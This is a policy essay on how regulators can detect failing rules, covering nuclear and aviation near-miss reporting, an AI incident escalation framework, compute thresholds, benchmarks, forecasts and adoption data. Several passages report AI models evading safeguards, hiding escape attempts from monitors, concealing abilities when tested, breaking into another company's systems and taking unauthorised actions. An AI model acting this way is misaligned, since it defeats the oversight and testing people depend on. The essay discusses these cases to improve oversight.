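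After the near miss at Davis-Besse, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, wrote in a memo that at full power the water would quite possibly have dropped below the top of the core. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an engineer at another utility raised the same problem. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island later found that neither the company nor the NRC had told other plants what operators should do. On 28 March 1979, eighteen months after the near miss, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators made the same mistake as those at Davis-Besse, and the core was severely damaged. Davis-Besse had given the NRC a chance to notice that its rules concentrated too much on large leaks, although a 1974 government study had shown that small ones were much more likely and could be just as damaging.

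In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood their approach clearance and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no means of passing the details to other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Six weeks later, on 1 December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 took the same clearance as permission to descend to 1,800 feet and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

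Connell (2017), who directed the reporting system that NASA later built, writes that the FAA also heard about the United flight at the time. The NTSB found that the FAA had known for several years that pilots and controllers understood such clearances differently (findings reproduced in the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*).

The FAA or the NRC knew of the problem before each of these disasters. But these are famous failures, like Vioxx and the ignition switch, so we can't use them to estimate how often such warnings are false alarms.

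### Why pilots report to NASA

The FAA opened a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, explains that the airline pilots' union objected to the FAA receiving the reports. The FAA could suspend a pilot's licence, so pilots who reported their mistakes risked being punished for them. The union suggested sending the reports to NASA, which had aviation researchers but no power over pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and has since received more than 2.3 million reports.

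Reporting to NASA is voluntary and confidential. Analysts remove anything that could identify the reporter, and a regulation bars the FAA from using the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. According to NASA, a pilot who reports within ten days can also avoid the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another in the previous five years. About 42% of reports involve no broken rule, so fear of punishment is not the only reason people report.

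Former pilots, controllers and mechanics screen the reports, and NASA alerts whoever could fix a serious hazard. It has sent more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. That takes a lot of reading, but a false alarm at this stage wastes only an analyst's time.

NASA received just under 7,900 reports a month in 2017 and now generally receives more than 10,000. Because these are raw counts, the increase could reflect more flights or more willingness to report rather than greater danger.

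### Turning an event into a probability

A simple count of near misses gives a loose bolt the same weight as a near-meltdown. The NRC developed a more discriminating method in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. It set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

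Analysts start with a risk model of the plant, which sets out the chains of failures that could damage the core and gives each failure a probability. They set the probability of each failure that happened to 1 and recalculate. The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that such an event would damage the core.

In an invented example, core damage requires a valve to stick open (1 in 100), the operators to misread the situation (1 in 10) and the backup pumps to fail (1 in 50). The chance of all three is 1 in 50,000. Once the valve has stuck, only the last two failures remain uncertain, so the conditional probability of core damage is 1 in 500. A real model adds up the probabilities of many such chains. If a part was broken for months without causing an emergency, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over that period.

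The NRC classes an event as a precursor if the estimated probability that it would lead to core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if that probability is at least one in a thousand. The agency reports significant precursors to Congress and aims to have none in a year.

One of these also occurred at Davis-Besse. In February 2002, inspections and repairs at the plant revealed cracked nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel, where leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel to a thin inner lining. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) combined this damage with possible faults in the emergency cooling system and found that together they had raised the probability of core damage by six in a thousand, which is 6,000 times the programme's minimum.

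The final score took nearly three years, which is soon enough for reviewing a rule but too late for deciding whether to shut a plant. The NRC had faced that decision earlier, in November 2001, when its staff drafted an order that would have required Davis-Besse to shut down for inspection by the end of the year. The agency set the order aside and accepted a date in February, much as the FAA had set aside a draft order on the DC-10.

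### Two quantified warnings

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people. The same aircraft had nearly crashed the evening before. Software acting on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed its nose down until the crew switched off the motor that adjusts the tail. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's log entry didn't mention switching off the motor or the continuous stall warning, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew what had happened.

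The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a design change, the 737 MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 a second one crashed, in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. A congressional committee made the estimate public in December 2019.

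The estimate of fifteen crashes covered some 45 years. If the crashes were spread evenly, the chance of one in any three months was roughly 8%, and lower for the small fleet then in service. The estimate also assumed that nearly all crews would respond correctly, which the Lion Air crash had already put in doubt. The FAA treated the risk as tolerable for a short time, and no figure in the estimate would have obliged it to ground the aircraft.

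Data on close encounters between helicopters and airliners near Washington's Reagan airport existed for years before anyone added them up. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided there, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. In March the NTSB reported that helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases, about two a month, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the FAA could have used this information at any time to spot the trend.

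Pilots had been getting collision warnings about helicopters there since at least 2011. A regulator looking only for sudden increases might have seen nothing wrong, because a dangerous number of close passes had become normal. Raising an alarm would have required a fixed limit on close passes, set in advance.

These cases had plenty of data and analysts, but nobody had to act on the results. NASA also cannot make anyone fix a hazard identified in its alerts. The NTSB has slightly more leverage. Under a law that took effect in 1975, the Secretary of Transportation can refuse its recommendations but must answer each one in writing within 90 days.

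### What counts as a near miss for AI

In a near miss, one or more safeguards fail and only the last one prevents harm. For example, a model might write instructions for making a poison and a separate filter might block them, or an AI agent might try to delete a hospital's records and fail only because a human had to approve the command. A chatbot's refusal to write the poison instructions is not a near miss, because its first safeguard worked. Counting refusals would mostly measure how often people ask for such instructions.

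Testing is harder to classify. Engineers may remove a model's safeguards and deliberately provoke dangerous behavior to see what it can do. A regulator learns more about the developer's controls if the model does something dangerous that nobody was testing for, or nearly gets out of the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, so the event counted as an incident. If a firewall had stopped them at the last step, it would have been a near miss with the same lesson about containment, and outsiders might never have heard of it.

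Developers could borrow the NRC's method and ask how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail. If a human reviewer was the only safeguard left, and reviewers miss 5% of dangerous commands, the event would score 5%. But the NRC can draw on decades of data about pumps and valves, whose failures aren't deliberate. An AI model that has deliberately evaded one safeguard may also be good at evading others, so multiplying their separate failure rates could greatly understate the danger.

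A drop in near misses would also be ambiguous. Training a model until monitors catch no more escape attempts could produce a safer model or one that hides its attempts better.

### What the laws require

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) reports that no law in force as of April 2026 imposed a general duty to report AI near misses. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. Under California's SB 53, a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as a critical safety incident until the theft leads to harm. The law's only category that doesn't require harm covers a model deceiving its developer to escape control, and it may not have covered even OpenAI's incident.

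The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced on 23 July 2026, would require developers to report within 72 hours any unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control over a model, even if no one was harmed.

### The escalation framework

Even if developers reported near misses, an official would still have to decide which ones mattered. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through them in order:

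1. Did AI help to cause the event?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does the event share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of severity?
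6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries?

The result is to escalate, to send an alert or to discard the case. Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases.

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used an AI coding tool for espionage | Escalate |
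| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate |
| Researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
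| A military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not tell the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| A Russian network seeded chatbots' training data with propaganda | Escalate |

The Moltbook case is the clearest near miss. Researchers got into the database in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million authentication tokens, which give access to accounts. The case met the eighth criterion because little harm resulted, but an attacker could have done much more.

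The test is useful for finding gaps, but it can't provide a hit rate, because the same people designed the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results. Their judgement mattered most in the cases of the Grok images and the chatbot users. Neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm, and both escalated only because the assessors grouped many smaller harms together.

The ricin case shows a problem with the order of the framework's questions. Confirmed help from an AI model would have sent the case directly to the highest level under the third criterion, but the framework discarded it because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Early near-miss reports are often this uncertain. Adding a fourth possible result, keeping the case open until someone establishes the facts, would take little effort and suit such reports better.

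The school shooting case resembles Davis-Besse in that a company allegedly had a warning and did not pass it on. OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations. The framework excludes the case because AI was a possible means of detecting the threat, not a cause of the shooting. This is consistent with the framework's rules, but it leaves out a failure that a regulator would surely want to know about.

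Gomez and colleagues favour compulsory reporting because developers see most hazards first and have the least incentive to disclose them. The FAA's failure to attract reports in 1975 suggests that it also matters who receives them. In California, the emergency office receives the reports and the attorney general enforces the law, so the two roles are partly separate. But SB 53 has no equivalent of the pilots' waiver for a developer that promptly reports its own mistake, and it does not require any official to answer a warning.

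## Capability benchmarks and compute thresholds

Incident rates and near-miss reports are available only once a system is running. Developers can measure an AI model's capabilities before releasing it, so these measurements could give regulators more notice. Four kinds of capability measurement are in use, and each is a substitute for something harder to observe.

A public benchmark is a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of marking the answers. FrontierMath, for example, consists of extremely difficult mathematics problems that a computer can mark. The score is a proxy for general ability in a field. Benchmarks are fairly cheap to run, but a regulator can't tell from a high score in mathematics which legal assumption has failed.

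Tests for dangerous capabilities are closer to what safety laws are about. Testers check whether a model can break into a computer network or guide a novice through making a pathogen, as a proxy for the harm someone could do with it. Such evidence has already influenced a government. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the restricted release in April 2026 of Anthropic's model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House, which had been trying to reduce AI regulation, briefly considered government review of the most capable systems before release, then settled on a voluntary scheme in June. Officials responded quickly, although no threshold set in advance specified what they should do.

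The third measure is the length of task a model can finish. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five. This is a proxy for how much work someone could hand over to the model unsupervised. The horizon refers to human working time, so a model with a three-hour horizon may need only minutes to do a three-hour task.

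Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For the most common designs, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore need about 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, considers training compute a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more compute tend to do better on benchmarks. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes the same case but allows for "occasional surprising leaps". Developers can calculate training compute before training begins, so it is the earliest of the four measures, but it is also the furthest removed from actual harm.

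### The speed limit on exported computers

The United States has used a computing threshold to regulate a fast-moving technology before. Weapons designers use powerful computers, so exporters needed a licence to sell them to certain countries. The law defined "powerful" by a threshold in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that this threshold rose from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 1,500 in 1994. From 1996 it depended on the destination. The table shows the threshold for civilian buyers in a group of about 50 countries that included China and Russia.

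| Announced | Limit without a licence | Time since last change |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 3½ years |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 7 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 7 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 4 months |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 1 year |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new measure) | 4 years |

The limit rose 27-fold in the six years to January 2002, doubling about every 15 months. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit.

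The main problem remained after the threshold was raised. The law controlled individual machines, but engineers had learned to link ordinary computers into clusters. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), found that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when a single machine above 28,000 needed a licence. GAO called the controls ineffective. It also found MTOPS outdated because the measure depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored factors such as how quickly the computer could fetch data from memory.

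Officials had been warned earlier, when a 1995 Stanford study for the Departments of Commerce and Defense concluded that MTOPS was becoming a poor basis for export control. That warning was open to dispute, since GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked evidence for its claim that the computers had become uncontrollable. By 2001, however, GAO, a Defense Department advisory board and CSIS had all called for an end to MTOPS, but the government kept it for another five years. Its defenders argued that an imperfect benchmark was better than none, and that MTOPS at least gave everyone a common standard for all types of computer.

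GAO also objected to how presidents justified the increases. A 1997 law required them to tell Congress which computers were available abroad, what military uses the newly decontrolled computers might have, and how those uses would affect national security. The report justifying the August 2000 increase covered only 22 of 172 known military uses. It based the 28,000 limit on computers that industry expected to have on sale within months, and the government abandoned that limit after little more than four months. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the increase to 190,000 was also poorly justified. GAO suggested that Congress require a full assessment before any further change, but Congress did not do so.

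The replacement came into force in April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) counts only high-precision calculations, in trillions per second. It multiplies the count by 0.9 for vector processors (specialised supercomputer chips that the government considered most important for national security) and by 0.3 for others. The limit was 0.75, so an ordinary machine needed a licence above 2.5 trillion calculations per second, and a vector machine above about 0.83 trillion. The new formula did not make clusters controllable. The bureau set the limit partly because clusters were already running in China, and concentrated on the expensive specialised machines it could still hope to control.

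When the bureau changed the metric, it also had to find every figure that depended on it. It discovered a related 500 MTOPS figure that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" through several rounds of increases. Another control, on exports to countries accused of supporting terrorism, still began at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386, a chip from the 1980s. If an AI law mentions a compute threshold in several places, an update could easily miss some of them too.

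GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) could not establish why officials had chosen a limit of 0.75 over the others they considered, because the officials had not documented their steps. Of the 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed since 2002 with extensive export conditions, 28 would no longer need a licence under the new limit. The Defense Department replied that technology changed too quickly to analyse every military use, and that computers became obsolete within three to six years. GAO answered that a computer the US government no longer found useful could still be useful to another country's military.

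The new limit also rose repeatedly. The United States sets it with some 40 other countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, and their decisions take time to reach US law. The countries agreed on an increase in December 2009, and the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule adopting it in June 2011, 18 months later. Other increases followed in 2012, 2014 and 2016. The bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised the limit from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops, 15 months after the countries had agreed on the change. The bureau explained that 70 would leave room for a few years' growth.

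These limits depended much more on what the market offered than on what was dangerous. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958 MTOPS computer, and by 2002 exporters could send China a computer 200 times as fast without a licence. That is defensible for an export control, which achieves little once the buyer can get the same machine elsewhere. The reasoning applies less easily to AI safety laws, which are meant to make developers manage risks. A developer can still do that when a hundred competitors have equally capable models.

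### 10^25 and 10^26

American thresholds are ten times the EU's 10^25 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California, New York and Illinois now use the same figure in their laws on frontier models. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, no model on the market had crossed that threshold when the order was issued, and Grok 3 became the first in February 2025.

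*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that in April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10^25 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). Steady percentage growth between the April 2025 counts and those medians would give about 65 models above 10^25 and 11 above 10^26 in December 2026. The second figure is particularly rough because it starts from only two models. Crossing California's threshold still takes a very large developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by outside estimates, neither Mistral in France nor Cohere in Canada had crossed it by the end of July 2026.

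Developers don't always publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI looks for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP partly by searching for benchmark scores at least as high as those of the weaker models known to exceed that threshold. This works as long as capability and compute stay closely linked, an assumption a regulator would want to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the AI Act nor the executive order included an independent technical way to verify the compute that developers report.

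Better algorithms are the first of three developments weakening the link between compute and capability. If they cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 3 × 10^24 next year and about 10^23 after four years, well below either threshold.

Distillation has the same effect and doesn't require new algorithms. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model acquires much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the state removed that provision in March 2026 when it amended the law to adopt California's wording.

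Finally, developers can use more computation when a model answers a question. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before replying, so a customer who pays for more computation may get a more capable system from the same trained model. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the AI Act's threshold nor the former US order's covers this computation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in general had grown 2.6-fold. AI computation outside the thresholds is therefore probably growing faster than the computation they cover. Export controls had a similar problem because the law measured individual machines, which users combined into clusters.

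A compute threshold can cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones. The Center for Data Innovation worries that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP will soon cover a couple of hundred models, including many that pose no catastrophic risk, while missing small models that do. It wants Congress to have a federal agency define covered models by their capabilities and update the definition regularly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a simpler proposal, to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. Based on the April 2025 count, that would have cut the number of models covered from about 30 to two. It would also have left out more distilled models.

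A large number of models above a threshold is weak evidence that the threshold is too low. A count of 200 would be a good reason to raise it if most of those models were harmless, but a good reason to keep it if 200 developers could each release a model able to help a terrorist. Only testing the models can show which is true. Compute is better suited to choosing which models to test first, since a regulator can learn it early and with little effort. The results of dangerous-capability tests can then determine which duties apply. A regulator would also have to test some models below the threshold to find dangerous models that the threshold misses.

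### How far a measure moves between reviews

A measure with a doubling time of *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. If it doubles every four months, it grows 8-fold in a year and 4,096-fold in four years. The table compares that pace with the two growth rates Epoch AI measured and with the old computer export limit. The middle column uses 15 months because the United States took that long to adopt the 2021 increase into law.

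| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 15 months | Growth in 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 4 months | 8-fold | 13-fold | 4,096-fold |
| Capacity for running AI agents | 5.4 months | 4.6-fold | 7-fold | 450-fold |
| Computing capacity in general | 8.7 months | 2.6-fold | 3-fold | 46-fold |
| Computer export limit, 1996–2002 | 15 months | 1.7-fold | 2-fold | 9-fold |

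Export officials could take more than a year to change a limit, and by then the new limit was out of date by a factor of about two. The same delay today would leave a limit on agent capacity out of date by a factor of seven. These figures describe hardware and its use, and a model's abilities may not grow at the same rate.

The equation also gives the longest sensible gap between reviews. To keep a measure from growing more than tenfold between reviews, the difference between the European and Californian thresholds, a regulator would need a review every 13 months if the measure doubled every four months, or every 29 months if it grew at the pace of general computing capacity. A fixed four-year cycle would be too slow in both cases. But reviews take staff, and a regulator that reopened its threshold every few months might do as badly as the US government did in 2000, when it changed the limit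 twice without adequately justifying either change.

### How benchmarks expire

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which people can solve every environment. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). If a bill had named ARC-AGI-3 in March and taken as long to pass as the AI Act, it would still have been more than two and a half years from becoming law when a model scored 100%.

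A benchmark can hardly distinguish between models once they approach full marks. A model that scores 97% makes half as many mistakes as one that scores 94%, but the difference in scores looks trivial. This matters less for a review trigger, because the score has to cross the threshold only once. The benchmark still has to be replaced afterwards, so a law that uses one should specify who will choose the next one. Task length has no maximum score, but measuring it becomes slow and expensive as tasks get longer, because skilled people have to be timed doing them. A six-hour horizon that doubled every four months would reach a working month in about a year and a half.

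If a test's questions and answers appear in the training data, the model may have memorized them. This contamination can inflate the score and give a regulator a false alarm. To prevent this, testers can keep the questions secret or write new ones. Contamination is a poor explanation for recent progress in mathematics, because AI has been solving problems whose answers nobody had. It seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

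Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a result can depend on the test setup, which includes the instructions, tools and software around the model. A legal duty that began at 90% would have applied to Astra on one setup but not on the other. Testers should keep the setup the same when tracking progress over time, but use the best setup they can build when checking whether a model is dangerous, since a determined attacker would do so too. A law should state which approach its threshold requires. Even then there may be close calls, as Anthropic has found with its own capability thresholds.

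The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. If it hides an ability, the test misses a danger and the regulator's hit rate falls. Testers can make hiding harder by training a copy of the model on the tested skill before measuring it, disguising tests as ordinary work, and checking the results against records of real use. None of these methods is certain to work against a model that is good at spotting tests. But a bad result counts even if the model suspected a test. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases, across ten test runs, of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. A clean result from those runs would have been much weaker evidence, because the agents might have behaved well only for the test.

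### The record of forecasts

If laws take years and capabilities double in months, lawmakers could set a threshold for where they expect AI to be when the law takes effect, as the US government did on a small scale with its 28,000 MTOPS limit. Such a threshold depends on accurate forecasts. Benjamin Todd, who writes about advanced AI, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead typically took six to 18 months.

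| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, annualised | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
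| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters on both benchmarks, but his forecasts were still far too low. He gives two reasons. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Second, he misread low scores. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, so a benchmark can look almost static shortly before scores rise quickly. Regulators who wait for a score to look impressive would make the same mistake.

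These misses are not independent. If one faster trend drove progress in mathematics, programming and revenue, forecasters who underestimated it would get all three wrong for the same reason. The table's five rows therefore provide less evidence than five independent results would, and a slowdown could make the next set of forecasts too high. But Todd says most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

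Forecasts over a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median predictions with year-end results. On FrontierMath, forecasters expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, they expected 60% and models scored 72.6%. Their worst miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they expected 62% and models reached 82%. This miss is a problem for regulators because hacking is one of the dangers that frontier AI laws are meant to address.

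So a lawmaker who has to rely on a forecast should look about a year ahead and plan for the faster end of the range. Planning for the median would have left too little time on most of these questions. Tying the review to the measurement itself is safer still. Suppose a legislature had decided in August 2025 to reopen its AI rules once models had nearly mastered FrontierMath. A review scheduled using Todd's forecast of 97% in 2030 would still be more than three years away, while one triggered by a score of 90% would have begun by September 2026.

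## Adoption levels and vendor concentration

The number of people an AI failure would harm depends on exposure, which capability tests don't measure. Exposure is the denominator of an incident rate, but it can also be a signal by itself. Adoption levels show how many people a failure could reach. Vendor concentration, the extent to which customers depend on the same few suppliers, shows how many people a single failure would affect at once. Neither directly shows whether a rule is sound, because a rule can still work after a product gains a billion users.

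### What to count

The number of users is how many people used a product at least once in some period, usually a week or a month. Intensity is how much each of them uses it, for example in messages a day or in hours of unsupervised work by an AI agent. High-stakes use is use where a mistake could do serious damage, such as choosing a drug dose or running a power grid. Any of these measures can change without the others, and AI companies mostly publish the number of users.

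ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion by early December, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. In July, OpenAI announced that it had more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). "Active" can mean active in the past day, week or month, so these figures are comparable only if they use the same period.

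OpenAI has also published a little data on how heavily people use ChatGPT. In Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI har bikket én milliard brukere*, it reports that people send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up and use ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of task. Some of that increase may appear only because people who lost interest dropped out of the comparison. But if the average user did send 50% more messages while the number of users grew by a third, total messages would have doubled.

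High-stakes use is the hardest to find out about. OpenAI counts more than two million businesses as customers, but a bakery that writes menus with ChatGPT and a hospital that uses it to summarise patients' notes each count as one.

### Youth vaping

American data on teenage vaping come closer to what a regulator would want. The National Youth Tobacco Survey, which began in 1999, asks students in grades 6 to 12 which tobacco products they have used in the past 30 days and how often. Cullen, Ambrose and colleagues, in *Notes from the Field*, reported a sharp rise in vaping among high-school students between 2017 and 2018. The last row of the table is the product of the first two rows.

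| US high-school students | 2017 | 2018 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaped in the past 30 days | 11.7% | 20.8% | 78% |
| Share of those vapers who did so on 20 or more days | 20.0% | 27.7% | 39% |
| Frequent vapers as a share of all students | 2.3% | 5.8% | 146% |

Frequent vaping grew almost twice as fast as vaping in general. Since nicotine is addictive, frequent vaping is probably the better guide to the harm, and a survey that asked only whether students had vaped would have missed it.

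The jump undermined a decision the FDA had made a year earlier. E-cigarettes legally needed the agency's authorisation, but in August 2017 it gave makers of products already on sale until August 2022 to comply, as its acting head later told Congress (Woodcock (2021), in *An Epidemic Continues*). The agency saw e-cigarettes as a possible way for adults to stop smoking. Youth use also looked stable, at 11.3% of high-school students in 2016 and 11.7% in 2017.

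In September 2018, the FDA sent more than 1,300 warning letters and fines to shops that had sold e-cigarettes to minors. It also indicated that it might revisit the 2022 deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Warns of Youth Epidemic of E-Cigarette Use, Faces Regulatory Challenges*. The survey gave the FDA a reason to act, but nothing required it to reopen the deadline. A federal court forced the change when it struck down the 2017 policy in May 2019, and manufacturers had to apply by September 2020.

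Sales figures could have given an earlier warning. *Electronic Cigarette Sales in the United States, 2013–2017*, by King, Gammon and colleagues, used data from shop tills, which arrive in four-week blocks. Sales of JUUL, a small device shaped like a USB stick, rose from 2.2 million units in 2016 to 16.2 million in 2017, and by December JUUL was the market leader. A regulator watching these data would have seen the surge by early 2018, perhaps ten months before Cullen and colleagues published the survey results in November. But tills don't record customers' ages, so the sales data were more ambiguous than the survey. The buyers could have been adults giving up cigarettes, in which case the FDA's policy was working.

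The repair also had a gap, because when the FDA announced in January 2020 that it would act against flavoured cartridges, which JUUL used, it gave flavoured disposable devices lower priority. The share of high-school vapers using disposables rose from 2.4% in 2019 to 26.5% in 2020. Even so, the number of young vapers fell by 1.8 million that year. Science News' *Drop in vaping drives tobacco product use by U.S. youth* reports that about 20% of middle- and high-school students vaped in 2019, and the FDA's *National Youth Tobacco Survey* puts the figure for 2025 at 5.2%. The total and the breakdown by product were both useful, since the total alone would have hidden the switch to disposables.

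A data series like this depends on continued funding. In April 2025, the Trump administration closed the office at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that ran the National Youth Tobacco Survey and stopped collecting that year's data (Glantz, 2026, *FDA releases 2025 NYTS data without any analysis*). It later restored the survey and handed it to the FDA. The FDA also decides which e-cigarettes may be sold, so it may have a reason to prefer a low count of the children who use them.

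Vaping is also an unusually easy case, because teenage use was what the rules were meant to prevent. Growth in chatbot use is not a harm in the same way. A closer parallel for AI would be the number of children using a companion app designed for adults.

### The 180-day e-mail rule

Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act in 1986 to update privacy laws that Senator Patrick Leahy called "hopelessly out of date", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act*. The new law required investigators to get a warrant, based on probable cause, before reading e-mail that a provider had stored for 180 days or less. For older messages, a subpoena was enough if the customer received notice at some point.

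The House Judiciary Committee's *Email Privacy Act* (2016), a report on a bill to abolish the 180-day distinction, traces the distinction to the storage limits of 1986. People could not keep many messages then, so Congress treated any older than 180 days as abandoned. Calabrese (2015), of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told the committee that nobody had contemplated long-term storage when disks were so expensive.

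Cheap storage made that assumption false. Google launched Gmail in 2004 with a gigabyte of free space and encouraged people to keep their messages. A count of e-mail users would have risen throughout the 1990s without revealing any fault in the rule, because the rule would have been reasonable even for a hundred million people who cleared their inboxes every month. The useful signal was the share of stored mail older than 180 days. Providers could have calculated it at almost no cost, but no law required them to.

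In 2010, a federal appeals court ruled on a case in which the government had obtained 27,000 of a suspect's e-mails without a warrant. It held that people reasonably expect privacy in mail stored with a provider, and that the law was unconstitutional where it allowed such searches. The Justice Department soon began getting warrants for e-mail in all criminal cases, and made this its policy in 2013. Even the president of the association of federal prosecutors, Cook (2015), testified that by 2010 the rule had become inconsistent with how people used and stored e-mail.

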